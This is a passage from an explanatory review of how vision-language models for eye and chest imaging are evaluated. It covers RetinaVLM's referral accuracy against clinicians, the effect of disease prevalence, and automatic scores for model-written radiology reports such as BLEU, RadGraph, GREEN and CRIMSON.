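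The junior ophthalmologists missed three more urgent patients than the model, and 9.1% of their urgent calls were wrong. This means they found about 20 urgent patients, missed 9 and raised 2 false alarms, for an F1 of 40 / (40 + 2 + 9) = 0.78, which also matches the published value. The counts are approximate because two juniors judged the patients and the published figures probably combine their answers. For the opticians, Holland and colleagues treated all 95 patients as urgent referrals, of which 66 were false alarms.

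| | RetinaVLM-Specialist | Junior ophthalmologists | Opticians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent patients found (of 29) | 23 | About 20 | 29 |
| Urgent patients missed | 6 | About 9 | 0 |
| False alarms (of 66) | 17 | About 2 | 66 |
| Sensitivity | 79% | 69% | 100% |
| Specificity | 74% | 97% | 0% |
| False discovery rate | 42.5% | 9.1% | 69.5% |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.47 |

The model's advantage in sensitivity is a difference of three patients among only 29 urgent cases. The 95% interval runs from about 62% to 90% for the model and from 51% to 83% for the juniors, so chance could easily explain the difference. The juniors' advantage in specificity is much less likely to be due to chance.

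All 17 false alarms were for patients at moderate risk, so the model called none of the 25 healthy patients urgent. The false alarms are less serious than they look because the clinic wanted to see those 17 patients within 18 weeks anyway, and the model's error would have brought their appointments forward.

The other models, all from 2024 or earlier, did much worse. GPT-4o scored 0.50, LLaVA-Med 0.39, the image-only RETFound 0.37, RetinaVLM-Base 0.26 and Med-Flamingo zero. Calling every patient urgent without looking at a scan would score 0.47. Holland and colleagues write that GPT-4o outperformed the opticians overall, but it scored 0.03 higher than this rule, with a 95% interval of 0.36 to 0.62.

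They also describe RetinaVLM-Specialist as comparable to the juniors, and the two F1 intervals, 0.52–0.79 and 0.64–0.89, do overlap. However, the McNemar test in the preprint by Holland and colleagues strongly favours the juniors, with a p-value below one in a billion. The test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c)

where b is the number of patients whom only the juniors classified correctly and c is the number whom only the model did. The statistic can never be larger than b. Its reported value is 39.9, so b must be at least 40, but the model made only 23 errors on the urgent level. The test must have covered all three levels. If it counted each patient once, the model chose the wrong level for at least 40 of the 95 patients, and at least 17 of those errors did not involve the urgent level and so left its F1 score unchanged.

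### Why the opticians' figures are not a fair score

The opticians have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0% because the hospital's set of patients includes nobody whom an optician had examined and sent home, rightly or wrongly.

Suppose the opticians had examined 2,000 people, referred these 95 and did not refer the other 1,905, 5 of whom had wet AMD. Their sensitivity would be 29 of 34, or 85%, and their specificity 1,900 of 1,966, or 97%. The hospital would still have received the same 95 patients. At the specificity it showed in the study, RetinaVLM-Specialist would raise about 506 false alarms among all 2,000 people, compared with the opticians' 66.

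The false discovery rate is the only figure the set measures for opticians. Almost 70% of their referrals did not need urgent care, close to the 74.2% in the hospital's audit. The model's rate of 42.5% is not comparable because the model judged only patients whom opticians had already referred. Holland and colleagues write that RetinaVLM-Specialist cut incorrect urgent referrals almost fourfold, from 66 to 17. That reduction applies to using the model as a second filter after an optician, where it would also have delayed or turned away 6 of the 29 patients who needed urgent treatment. The study therefore does not support the claim that the model surpasses opticians at referral.

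Some over-referral is also reasonable, because missing a case can do more harm than referring someone unnecessarily. *Diabetic retinopathy screening in a high-latitude rural population of Northern Norway* cites earlier evidence that graders without specialist retinal training tend to grade too severely, and finds a similar pattern. Its graders detected 98.8% of patients with diabetic retinopathy and missed only one who needed referral, but graded 13 people without the disease as mild cases.

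### Fewer urgent cases, more false alarms

In the referral set, 31% of patients needed urgent care. The share would be far lower among people who walk into an optician's for an eye test. If π is the share of people with urgent disease, the false discovery rate is

(1 − specificity)(1 − π) / [sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity)(1 − π)]

The table applies the rates from the study to 10,000 people, of whom 200, or 2%, are urgent cases.

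| | Found | Missed | False alarms | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaVLM-Specialist | 159 | 41 | 2,524 | 94% |
| Junior ophthalmologists | 138 | 62 | 297 | 68% |

The juniors' false discovery rate rises from 9% to 68%, close to the opticians' 69.5% in the study. Much of what looks like poor judgment by opticians may come from the mix of people they see. An ophthalmologist as accurate as the juniors could make just as large a share of needless referrals when working in a high-street practice.

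However, these rates may not hold in screening. RetinaVLM-Specialist raised false alarms for 17 of 41 patients at moderate risk and none of 25 healthy ones. If 1,000 of the 10,000 people had moderate signs and 8,800 were healthy, it would raise about 415 false alarms in the moderate group. The number among healthy people is uncertain, because zero out of 25 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 11%, which would add nearly 1,000 false alarms. Sensitivity could also fall, because screening would find patients at an earlier stage, and the model was worse at detecting small amounts of fluid than large ones.

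A system from Singapore shows the effect of prevalence on real images. Soh, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *An integrated language-vision foundation model for conversational diagnostics and triaging*, describe Meta-EyeFM, which they designed for primary eye care. It reads photographs of the retina, which are cheaper to take than OCT scans. The team tested it for AMD twice on the same Singaporean collection:

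| Test set | Share with AMD | Sensitivity | Specificity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full collection, 3,961 photographs | 6% | 73.5% | 76.0% | 0.26 |
| 100 with AMD and 100 without | 50% | 78.0% | 73.0% | 0.77 |

The system distinguished the two groups about equally well in both tests, but its F1 score almost tripled when the team balanced the groups. In the full collection, about 84% of its AMD diagnoses were wrong.

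The same happens in routine care. *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* reports on 1,051 adults with diabetes whom a clinic screened in 2025 with DAIRET, an image classifier rather than a VLM. Only 25 had disease serious enough to refer. DAIRET flagged 271 people, including all 25, so 91% of those it flagged did not need referral. Its specificity was 76%, close to RetinaVLM-Specialist's. Such a system may still reduce the number of photographs specialists have to grade. DAIRET cleared 780 people, although an ophthalmologist graded the photographs anyway for the study. Because there were only 25 cases, its true sensitivity could be as low as 86%.

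### Weighing missed cases against false alarms

The F1 formula gives a missed patient and a false alarm the same weight. Net benefit, a standard measure in medical statistics, lets a clinic choose its own weights:

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × p / (1 − p)

Here N is the number of patients, and TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives. The clinic sets p, the lowest probability of urgent disease at which it would want to see a patient within two weeks. A clinic that would accept nine needless urgent appointments to find one urgent patient has a p of 10%, so each false positive subtracts one ninth as much as a true positive adds.

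The table shows the net benefit per 100 patients in the referral set for three such choices.

| Needless urgent appointments the clinic would accept per patient found | 3 | 6 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaVLM-Specialist | 18.2 | 21.2 | 22.2 |
| Junior ophthalmologists | 20.4 | 20.7 | 20.8 |
| Seeing every patient urgently | 7.4 | 18.9 | 22.8 |

The juniors do best if the clinic would accept fewer than 5 needless appointments per patient found, and the model does best between 5 and about 8. Above that, seeing everyone the opticians refer is better than using either filter. The model's range is narrow because it finds only three more patients than the juniors but raises 15 more false alarms. These figures treat every false alarm as a wasted appointment, which undervalues the model because its 17 false alarms were patients due a routine visit.

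Among the 10,000 people in the screening example, the comparison shifts sharply in the juniors' favour. The model finds about 21 more urgent patients than they do but raises 2,227 more false alarms, so a clinic should prefer it only if it would accept more than 100 needless appointments to find one more urgent patient. If the clinic would accept only nine, the model's net benefit is negative (159 − 2,524/9 = −121 patients), which is worse than referring nobody.

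### When doctors disagree about the rule

The juniors and seniors in the study followed slightly different referral rules. Fluid in the retina can come from new blood vessels or from traction, which is when the gel inside the eye pulls on the retina. The injections for wet AMD do not treat fluid caused by traction, so the juniors did not refer patients whose fluid probably had this cause. The seniors preferred urgent appointments for these patients as well, to rule out new vessels.

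The models' instructions included the seniors' protocol, which treats any fluid as urgent. Holland and colleagues write that RetinaVLM-Specialist correctly referred more patients as a result. Some of its lead in sensitivity therefore comes from this rule, and juniors who followed it might have correctly referred the same patients.

The published figures suggest that the two juniors often disagreed. If the figures are averages for the two, the pair gave 40 correct urgent answers out of a possible 58 and raised 4 false alarms. The senior panel ruled only on disagreements, so when one junior missed an urgent patient, the other had almost certainly flagged that patient. The juniors would then have disagreed on about 18 of the 29 urgent patients, and the seniors would have chosen the urgent level in about 18 of 22 disagreements overall. This fits the seniors' preference for seeing anyone with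 fluid.

The difference between the juniors' and seniors' referral rules also affects the model's false alarms. When both juniors attributed fluid to traction and chose a routine referral, the panel never saw the case, so routine referral became the correct answer. A model that followed the seniors' rule would then be scored as raising a false alarm, in addition to the incorporation bias that already favoured the juniors in staging. Setting one rule for everyone before the test and having the seniors check all patients with fluid would separate reading errors from policy differences.

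### Correct descriptions, wrong referrals

RetinaVLM-Specialist sometimes reported small signs that were not in the image, but its most common error in the referral test was to describe the scan accurately and then choose the wrong referral level. In both failures that Holland and colleagues print in full, the model correctly reports that there is no fluid but still gives the wrong recommendation. A doctor could catch this kind of error without seeing the scan, because the report contradicts the recommendation.

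Software could catch it too. The clinic's protocol is short enough for an ordinary program to apply, so the VLM would only have to list the signs. Holland and colleagues did not test this approach, which would remove errors in applying the protocol to the signs but would not help when the model reports fluid that isn't there or misses fluid that is.

There is still a reason to keep the rule in the instruction. RETFound tied with RetinaVLM-Specialist on staging but scored only 0.37 on referral, against the VLM's 0.67. Many urgent patients in the referral set had small pockets of fluid above an otherwise intact pigment layer, and the training archive lacked such images. RETFound would need new training images to learn these cases, whereas the VLM received the clinic's protocol as text. A hospital with a different protocol could in principle edit that text, although this is less attractive when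 the model often fails to follow it.

Newer models have similar trouble moving from findings to decisions. In *Can Multimodal Large Language Models Understand OCT?*, Fu, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested 20 VLMs on 10,076 multiple-choice questions about OCT images. The best score was 75.8% on questions about what is visible and 42.9% on questions about disease assessment, treatment and follow-up, where guessing would score 25%. GPT-5.4-mini scored highest on visible features but only 38.5% on the clinical questions. The gap does not prove that reasoning is the weak step, because a model that misreads the image can also get the clinical question wrong. Most of the models tested were also small or older, and none were among the strongest of late 2026.

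Another approach is to have models choose from set options instead of writing free text. *RetiJev* (2026) argues that free text is a poor fit for decisions with a fixed set of answers, such as urgency, and that language models follow guidelines inconsistently. It trained small models on eye-care material to choose among the options. On questions that required grading by a guideline, these models beat both comparison methods by 10 to 23 percentage points, and they took less than a sixth of a second per case. Such a model writes no report that could contradict its choice, but this also leaves the doctor without a report to check.

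### Referral and triage in primary eye care

Unlike RetinaVLM, Meta-EyeFM uses a language model to read the user's question and pass the photograph to one of eight image models, each trained for one kind of task, such as detecting a disease or grading its severity. The language model does not interpret the photograph for diagnosis. In the version published in December 2025, Soh and colleagues report that it chose the right image model 96.8% of the time, down from 100% in the preprint.

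Meta-EyeFM had an overall F1 of 0.853 on 60 photographs that were also read by four ophthalmologists, two of them residents, and four optometrists. One ophthalmologist scored 0.857, the other three scored between 0.787 and 0.794, and the optometrists scored between 0.752 and 0.806. Glaucoma accounts for most of the system's lead. There were 10 glaucoma cases, and three of the eight readers found none of them. Doctors normally also use a visual field test to diagnose glaucoma, so having only a photograph put the readers at a disadvantage. On age-related macular degeneration, the system's F1 of 0.769 was lower than every ophthalmologist's and in the middle of the optometrists' range. The photographs came from the same population study as the system's training images, which may have helped it.

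The Meta-EyeFM preprint mentions triage in its title, but its comparison scored only disease names, not decisions about who should see a specialist or how soon. The preprint cites a review in which referral accuracy ranged from 48.2% to 88.9% for optometrists and from 33% to 67.2% for general practitioners. Testing whether Meta-EyeFM would improve those figures requires a referral rule and a count of the patients each reader would refer.

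Other studies from 2026 test whether language models can judge urgency or sort referrals from text alone. Paris, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models accurately triage oculoplastic referrals?*, compared five models with expert triage on 100 fictional referrals they wrote for problems of the eyelids, tear ducts and eye socket. Writing fictional cases lets researchers include rare emergencies, but they also decide how many cases are urgent and how clearly each letter is written. Cardoso-Teixeira, Ambrósio and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Performance of Large Language Models in Ophthalmology Referral Triage*, used 3,831 real Portuguese referrals and ran each model three times to check its consistency. The models sorted the referrals into 16 symptom groups, which can help a clinic direct patients but does not determine how soon to see them.

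Adding images can make a model's answers worse. *Large language models for primary care ophthalmic education*, a review, describes a study of eye injuries in which GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, made the right diagnosis in 94% to 98% of cases from written records. Its accuracy fell to 63% when the researchers added photographs of the eye. A good triage score on text is therefore weak evidence that a system will triage well when it also has to read images.

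The type of image also affects who counts as needing referral. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* describes a study of 600 patients with diabetes at a community hospital. Adding OCT scans to photographs raised the number of patients ophthalmologists would refer from 45 to 75, and the number the AI system would refer from 53 to 85. A reference standard based on photographs alone would have classed the ophthalmologists' 30 additional patients as not needing referral.

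Referral tests also have to deal with unclear answers and unusable images. In *TeleMedBench*, a reply that gives no hint of urgency is scored as the middle level, so it earns credit whenever the middle level is right. Holland and colleagues counted such replies as failures. *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases* has a strong reference standard, in which three retina specialists labelled 6,904 photographs without seeing one another's answers or the AI's output. But the researchers had already removed photographs that were too poor to grade, and a clinic still has to decide what to do with those patients.

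## Grading the reports that models write

A written report can contain several kinds of error at once, whereas a stage or a referral level is either right or wrong. A report on an eye scan can omit fluid, invent a cyst, put the fluid in the wrong layer or describe a doubtful shadow as definite disease. Only some of these errors would change the patient's treatment. Two good reports on the same scan may also share few words, because doctors use different terms and mention different amounts of normal anatomy. Graders need a rule for deciding which differences are errors and how much each error counts. Researchers either ask specialists to judge the reports or use software to compare them with specialists' reports.

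### Senior ophthalmologists as judges

Holland and colleagues drew 28 of their test images at random and collected three reports on each: one by GPT-4o, one by RetinaVLM-Specialist and one by a junior ophthalmologist. Two senior ophthalmologists rated the 84 reports without knowing their source. They looked at the scan first, then marked on a five-point scale how far they agreed that the report was correct, complete and concise. A correct report was accurate in its main observations and conclusions, and a complete one contained everything relevant that the image showed. A concise one made no claim that the image did not support, so this last criterion in effect checked for invented findings.

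The table shows how many of each author's 28 reports met each criterion, meaning that the senior agreed or strongly agreed.

| Criterion | GPT-4o | RetinaVLM-Specialist | Junior ophthalmologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4 | 18 | 25 |
| Complete | 5 | 18 | 24 |
| Concise | 4 | 18 | 22 |

GPT-4o repeatedly reported fluid under the retina that was not there. It also missed every instance of hypertransmission and subretinal hyperreflective material, which are the signs of late dry and inactive late wet disease. Its reports used specialist terms and could pass at first glance for an ophthalmologist's. Some of RetinaVLM-Specialist's errors were much smaller. In one case it correctly called a retina healthy but added a small cyst that did not exist. The junior clinician's report on the same scan wrongly linked a type of deposit to intermediate AMD.

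GPT-4o's deficit is far too large to be chance, but the gap between the specialist model and the juniors is less certain. The juniors fell short of "correct" on 3 images and the model on 10, but the published totals don't show how many of these images were the same. If the model also failed on the juniors' 3 images, it did worse on 7 images and better on none, a split that would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. If they never failed on the same image, the split is 10 to 3, and a gap that large would occur by chance about 9% of the time.

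Each senior rated all three reports on 14 of the images, and no report had two raters, so the study cannot measure how far the seniors agreed. A strict senior would have marked down all three sources, so the comparison between sources is more reliable than the percentages. A senior's dislike of one source's style would be a bigger problem, because the blinding was weak. GPT-4o's reports were the longest, even though the team had asked it for a brief report of at most 120 words and RetinaVLM-Specialist for an extensive one. After a few images, a rater could probably have recognized GPT-4o's reports by their length.

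The two juniors who wrote the 28 human reports also wrote the 330 reports used to train RetinaVLM-Specialist, so the model learned from them what to mention and how to phrase it. This probably made its reports hard to tell from theirs, which helped the blinding for that pair but widened the difference in style from GPT-4o. The team also treated the seniors' ratings as a quality check on the training reports. If 3 reports in 28 fall short of "correct", about 35 of the 330 training reports would too.

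The choice of raters matters. In *An Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Lung Cancer Classification*, the radiologist who annotated the dataset, and so decided what the model should learn, also rated its reports on 77 patients. The Turkish reports averaged 4.21 out of 5, and fluency scored highest of the five qualities rated. In *Can AI write reports like a radiologist?*, a board-certified radiologist and two residents rated lower-spine MRI reports without knowing which were AI-written. All three rated the radiologists' reports higher. The board-certified radiologist gave the AI's conclusions a median of 2 and the radiologists' a median of 4. Because the three raters reached the same verdict separately, it is unlikely to reflect one person's taste.

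### Counting the serious errors

A count of "correct" reports gives an invented harmless cyst the same weight as a missed case of active disease. Radiologists already have a way to distinguish such errors in RADPEER, the American College of Radiology's peer-review scheme, in which a second radiologist scores a colleague's report. A score of 1 means agreement, 2 means a disagreement over something easy to miss, and 3 means a disagreement over something most radiologists should catch. The letter b marks disagreements likely to matter to the patient, so 3b is the worst score.

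*Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* applied the scheme to X-rays from an emergency department. Three thoracic radiologists rated reports by five VLMs and the original reports by the hospital's radiologists, in random order and without knowing the source. Each VLM, and the hospital's radiologists as a group, received 1,434 ratings. The table shows the percentage of ratings in the worst categories.

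| Author of the report | 3b | 2b or 3b |
|---|---|---|
| AIRead | 5.3 | 20.3 |
| Radiologists | 13.9 | 30.3 |
| MedGemma | 16.8 | 27.9 |
| MAIRA-2 | 24.5 | 36.8 |
| MedVersa | 25.9 | 38.4 |
| Lingshu | 43.0 | 57.1 |

The raters disagreed seriously with about one in seven of the radiologists' own reports, so MedGemma's 16.8% was only three percentage points worse. MedGemma was significantly worse than the radiologists when only 3b scores were counted, but not when 2b scores were added. AIRead did better than the radiologists on both measures, while three of the five models did clearly worse, so a general verdict on "VLM reports" would be wrong for at least some of them.

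### Would a radiologist sign it?

Another way to grade a report is to ask whether a radiologist would accept it. This takes less time than counting errors and does not require a reference report. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable* describes a test in which seven thoracic radiologists judged the acceptability of reports written by KARA-CXR, a model trained on 8.8 million chest X-ray reports.

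According to ReachMD's *Clinical Validation Of Generative AI For Chest Radiograph Reporting* (2026), raters accepted 88.4% of the AI's reports and 89.2% of the radiologists' under the standard criterion, which allowed minor revision. When the criterion allowed no revision, raters accepted a smaller share of the AI's reports than of the radiologists'. The AI's reports were also more sensitive and less specific for abnormalities that needed referral, the same pattern RetinaVLM-Specialist showed against the juniors. Most of the thoracic radiologists surveyed did not think the AI's reports were reliable enough to replace a radiologist's.

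A 2026 study in the *American Journal of Roentgenology* compared four systems on 212 chest X-rays by how often radiologists accepted their reports. The figures quoted here are those that Harrison.ai, whose model came first, chose to publish. Seah writes in *Domain Beats Generalist Where It Counts* that radiologists accepted up to 75.5% of the reports by the company's Harrison.Rad 1 and between 16% and 57% of the others'. "Up to" means that 75.5% is the figure for the most generous reader.

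Mall and colleagues found that every reader preferred Harrison.Rad 1 to the other three systems, choosing its report for between 39.2% and 66.5% of the X-rays. One reader therefore did not choose its report for about 60% of the X-rays, despite preferring the system overall. Hallucination rates on 212 X-rays were 5.7% (12 reports) for Harrison.Rad 1, 10.8% (23) for Google's Gemini 2.5, 19.3% (41) for MAIRA-2 and 53.8% (114) for MedRAX. All four systems date from 2025 or earlier.

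Studies can define hallucination differently, which makes hallucination rates hard to compare. Dr. Hong, quoted by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) in February 2026, counts any mention of something absent from the model's input, such as an earlier X-ray that never happened. A grader must know what the model received to catch that error. Hong estimates that 15% to 20% of generated reports contain hallucinations or unsupported statements, and expects the problem to be solved soon.

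In a separate challenge run by Mass General Brigham and the American College of Radiology in 2025, 113 participants made 2,840 blind judgments on 117 cases. They rated Harrison.Rad 1's reports acceptable 65.4% of the time and radiologists' reports 79.6% of the time. The 14-point gap is more informative than the 65.4% alone, because a model that matched radiologists would have scored only about 80%.

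Acceptance also drifts as readers get used to a tool. Applied Radiology's *AI-Generated Radiology Reports Show Promise in Reducing Reading Times* describes five radiologists who read 756 chest X-rays with AI drafts. The share of drafts they approved without edits rose from 54.6% to 60.2% over the study. In *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*, Stempniak quotes the researchers' caution that the change did not necessarily affect the accuracy of the final reports, and that exposure to AI drafts may shift what readers are willing to accept. A study that measures acceptance should mix the order of cases and report authors so that the drift does not favour whichever system the readers saw last.

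### Comparing words with a reference report

Specialists cannot read 10,000 reports every time a developer changes a model. Developers therefore use automatic scores, most of which compare the model's report with the one a radiologist wrote for the same image. A small invented example shows what the scores reward. Suppose the radiologist wrote this reference report on a chest X-ray:

*There is a left tension pneumothorax. The heart size is normal. There is no pleural effusion. There is a right lung nodule.*

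A tension pneumothorax is air trapped around a lung under pressure, and it can kill within minutes. Two models write the following reports.

- **Report A:** *There is no pneumothorax. The heart size is normal. There is no pleural effusion. There is a right lung nodule.*
- **Report B:** *Tension pneumothorax on the left. Cardiac silhouette not enlarged. No fluid around the lungs. Left lung nodule.*

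Any doctor would prefer Report B, which identifies the emergency but places the nodule in the wrong lung, to Report A, which wrongly rules out the emergency but is otherwise correct.

BLEU, a score that researchers developed for machine translation, counts shared words and phrases. The version called BLEU-2 uses single words and pairs of neighbouring words:

BLEU-2 = b × √(p₁ × p₂)

Here p₁ is the share of the candidate's words that also occur in the reference, p₂ is the same share for word pairs, and b is a penalty for short candidates, equal to exp(1 − r/c) when the candidate has c words and the reference has a larger number r. In report A, 19 of 20 words and 17 of 19 pairs match, and b is 0.90, which gives a score of 0.83. In report B, 7 of 17 words and 2 of 16 pairs match, and b is 0.75, which gives a score of 0.17. The dangerous report scores far higher than the useful one because writing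 "no" in place of "a left tension" lowers report A's score very little.

To rely less on exact wording, BERTScore converts both texts into embeddings and measures how close they are. Texts that are close in wording or topic can still disagree on the facts. In *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity*, Alzughaibi (2026) had a model called RadVLM write reports on 3,000 chest X-rays. The average BERTScore for the concluding sections was 0.498, while the average for factual agreement in the findings, by the RadGraph measure described next, was 0.251. The two scales are not directly comparable, but the RadGraph score alone implies that the findings often differed from the radiologist's.

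### Comparing findings

RadGraph is a program that extracts medical terms from a report and labels each one, for example as an observation that is present or one that is absent. It also records relations between the terms, such as which finding lies in which part of the body. For the terms,

F1 = 2 × matching terms / (terms in candidate + terms in reference)

The program scores the relations in the same way, and RadGraph F1 is the average of the two scores. Labelling the example's terms by hand gives 11 in the reference. Report A has 9 terms, and all but "pneumothorax", which is labelled absent, match the reference, so its F1 for terms is 16/20, or 0.80. Report B has 11 terms and 5 matches, for an F1 of 10/22, or 0.45. The gap has narrowed, but report A still scores higher because "cardiac" doesn't match "heart" and missing an emergency lowers the score no more than missing any other term.

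In 2023 Yu, Endo and colleagues asked how well such scores agreed with radiologists. For 50 chest X-rays they chose four candidate reports each, every one the best match to the reference according to a different automatic score. Six board-certified radiologists then counted the errors in each report and marked which were clinically significant. The ratings, released as ReXVal, became the standard test for later scores. The same team used them to fit a combined score, RadCliQ, which is a weighted sum:

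RadCliQ = β₀ + β₁ × BLEU + β₂ × BERTScore + β₃ × SembScore + β₄ × RadGraph F1

SembScore compares the two reports on a checklist of 14 conditions. The team chose the weights β to bring the weighted sum, RadCliQ, as close as possible to the radiologists' error counts, so a lower RadCliQ is better. RadCliQ doesn't capture anything that all four of its component metrics miss, such as the urgency of a finding.

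More recent scores have a language model read both reports. GREEN (2024) asks the language model to list the findings that match and the errors that matter clinically:

GREEN = matching findings / (matching findings + significant errors)

If the language model counts normal statements as findings, reports A and B each have three matches and one significant error, so both score 0.75. The error in A is the missed pneumothorax, and the error in B is the nodule on the wrong side. GREEN separates significant errors from trivial ones but gives all significant errors the same weight.

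### Weighing errors by their consequences

Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026), in *CRIMSON*, published a score in March 2026 that weights each finding by its urgency. A language model, GPT-5.2, extracts the abnormal findings from both reports and ignores the normal ones, since radiologists differ in how many they mention. It then gives each finding a weight w, following a guide that the team wrote with chest radiologists:

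| Type of finding | Weight | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 1.0 | Tension pneumothorax |
| Needs action, but not urgently | 0.5 | Lung nodule |
| Needs no action but worth recording | 0.25 | Extra rib in the neck |
| Expected or harmless | 0 | Age-related wear of the spine |

The weight given to a finding depends on the patient. Calcium in the wall of the aorta is expected at age 75 and gets no weight, but at 25 it may need action.

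A finding that appears in both reports earns credit, reduced if the candidate got a detail wrong. Each significant mistake about a detail, such as the wrong lung, adds 0.5 to a penalty e, and the credit is w × w / (w + e). If C is the total credit, F the total weight of invented findings and W the total weight of the findings in the reference, the score is

S = (C − F) / W

A perfect report scores 1, as does a report of nothing abnormal when the reference also contains nothing abnormal. When F is larger than C, the score becomes −D / (1 + D), where D = F − C, so it never falls below −1.

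In the example, W is 1.0 for the pneumothorax plus 0.5 for the nodule, or 1.5. Report A gets 0.5 for the nodule, so it scores 0.5/1.5 = 0.33. Report B gets 1.0 for the pneumothorax and 0.5 × 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.25 for the misplaced nodule, so it scores 1.25/1.5 = 0.83.

| Score | Report A (misses the emergency) | Report B (misplaces the nodule) |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| RadGraph F1, terms only | 0.80 | 0.45 |
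| GREEN | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| CRIMSON | 0.33 | 0.83 |

The ranking reverses between the top and the bottom of the table. But 0.33 is a generous score for a report that could lead to a patient's death. On this scale, a blank "normal" report scores 0. Invented findings can push a score below 0, but missed findings can only reduce the credit a report has earned. Baharoon and colleagues chose this scale because they imagine a radiologist who starts from a normal template and corrects it, and report A would save that radiologist some typing. A clinic that planned to send out reports unchecked would need a different score, with a separate penalty for missed emergencies.

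### How well the scores agree with radiologists

Baharoon and colleagues compared the scores with the ReXVal error counts using Kendall's τ, which is the share of report pairs that the two methods rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Without ties, a τ of 0.70 means that they agree on 85% of the pairs. The table gives the lowest and highest τ across the four sets of 50 candidate reports.

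| Score | Kendall's τ with radiologists' counts of significant errors |
|---|---|
| RadCliQ | 0.12–0.35 |
| BLEU | 0.13–0.52 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.41–0.64 |
| GREEN | 0.62–0.70 |
| CRIMSON | 0.61–0.71 |
| GREEN's error count | 0.71–0.80 |
| CRIMSON's weighted error count | 0.77–0.80 |

The scores that use language models did better than most of the older ones, but CRIMSON's lead over GREEN is slight. GREEN's τ was higher in two of the four sets, and with 50 reports in each, the intervals overlap widely. Plain error counts also agreed better with the radiologists than the final scores did, partly because the radiologists' own figure was a count, with no bonus for correct findings. RadCliQ did poorly, which is odd because its developers fitted it to these same ratings. A difference in the software or the setup may explain this.

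The team then built two tests of its own. One, RadJudge, has 30 cases in which three chest radiologists agreed on how to rank several candidate reports. CRIMSON matched their ranking in all 30 cases, GREEN in 10, RadCliQ in 8 and BLEU in 4. The cases cover ten topics that the team had designed CRIMSON to address, such as the patient's age and the handling of normal findings. A score that doesn't use the patient's age cannot pass a case in which the ranking depends on age. This result therefore confirms that CRIMSON does what its developers intended, but it is a poor estimate of CRIMSON's lead over the other scores on ordinary reports.

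In RadPref, the second and broader test, three chest radiologists rated two candidate reports for each of 100 cases on a five-point scale. CRIMSON agreed with their preferences better than any other score did, and nearly as well as the radiologists agreed with one another. Some of the candidates were reports picked at random from other patients, which are easy to tell from good ones. GPT-5.2's labels for error severity matched those of the three radiologists 75% to 82% of the time, and most of the labels that didn't match differed by one level. A smaller open model trained to imitate GPT-5.2 came within four points of it, and a hospital could run the smaller model without sending patient reports to an outside company. CRIMSON's rules cover only chest X-rays, so scoring eye scans with it would require new ones.

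Another new score comes from researchers at Alibaba. Yuan, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *ClinFusion*, argue that asking a model for a complete report is unrealistic, because a radiologist reads an image with the reason for the scan in mind. Their method gives the model the regions of the body that matter for the patient. A language model then sorts the claims about those regions into matched, missed and hallucinated findings, from which the team calculates

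precision = matched / (matched + hallucinated)

recall = matched / (matched + missed)

and the F1 score that combines them. Separating the two shows whether a model tends to invent or to omit, which a single GREEN score hides.

Yuan and colleagues had six board-certified radiologists rank reports that ClinFusion (the team's own model), Gemini-3-Flash and the medical model Hulu-Med wrote for 300 CT and X-ray cases. The radiologists did not know which model wrote which report. ClinFusion's reports came first, and of 11 automatic scores, the team's own agreed best with the radiologists' rankings. The top-ranked reports may still be poor. By the team's score, ClinFusion-32B had the best F1 on one large set of chest CT scans, at 23.9 out of 100, compared with 20.2 for Gemini-3-Flash and 14.1 for GPT-5.2. On a set of abdominal scans, Gemini-3-Flash led with 23.4, and ClinFusion-32B had 16.1.

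Mall and colleagues also built their own score for Harrison.Rad 1.5. It extends RadGraph by recognizing synonyms and detecting contradictions, such as "no pneumothorax" where the reference reports one. RadGraph scored report A above report B because it does neither. By the new score, Harrison.Rad 1.5 came first on public chest X-rays. Three teams have now proposed new scores within months of each other, and the two with a reporting model to promote each found that their own model did best. To show which score to trust, a neutral group would have to test all three against the same radiologists' ratings.

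Every score in this family also depends on the reference report. In the emergency department study, raters disagreed seriously with 13.9% of the radiologists' reports. If a model correctly reports a finding that the radiologist missed, the finding is scored as false.

### Normal and abnormal X-rays

The largest comparison of report-writing models is ReXrank, a public ranking for chest X-rays. *ReXrank* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes its original setup, with eight automatic scores and a private collection of 10,000 studies from 67 American medical sites. *Automated Chest X-ray Report Generation Remains Unsolved* (Zhang, Acosta and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that brought the number of models to 24 by March 2025.

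The choice of score also changed the models' ranking here. MoERad-IU had the highest BLEU of all 24 models, 0.227, and an entry labelled GPT-4V had one of the lowest, 0.075, but their GREEN scores were almost identical, at 0.494 and 0.497. The entry labelled GPT-4V was actually the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which Holland and colleagues also tested. The model had probably written correct statements in words that the radiologists would not have used. Across the datasets, the scores based on language models mostly correlated below 0.60 with the older scores.

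The competition's clearest result is the difference between reports on normal and abnormal X-rays. The table shows the percentage of reports with no significant error when compared with the radiologist's report.

| Model | Normal studies | Abnormal studies |
|---|---|---|
| MAIRA-2 | 91.95 | 41.98 |
| MoERad-IU | 90.21 | 38.06 |
| MedVersa | 89.01 | 43.32 |

MedVersa had the highest rate on abnormal studies, 43.32%. Under a stricter standard, which rules out any error that would require action, its rate fell to 11.70%, and the best of the models named in the analysis, CXRMate-ED, reached 13.00%. A rate near 90% on normal studies is weak evidence that a model can read X-rays, because a model that wrote "normal chest" under every image would make almost no significant errors on those studies.

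The average over all studies therefore depends heavily on the case mix. In a clinic where 80% of X-rays are normal, MedVersa would write about 80% of its reports without a significant error. In a hospital ward where 20% are normal, the same model would write only about 52% without one.

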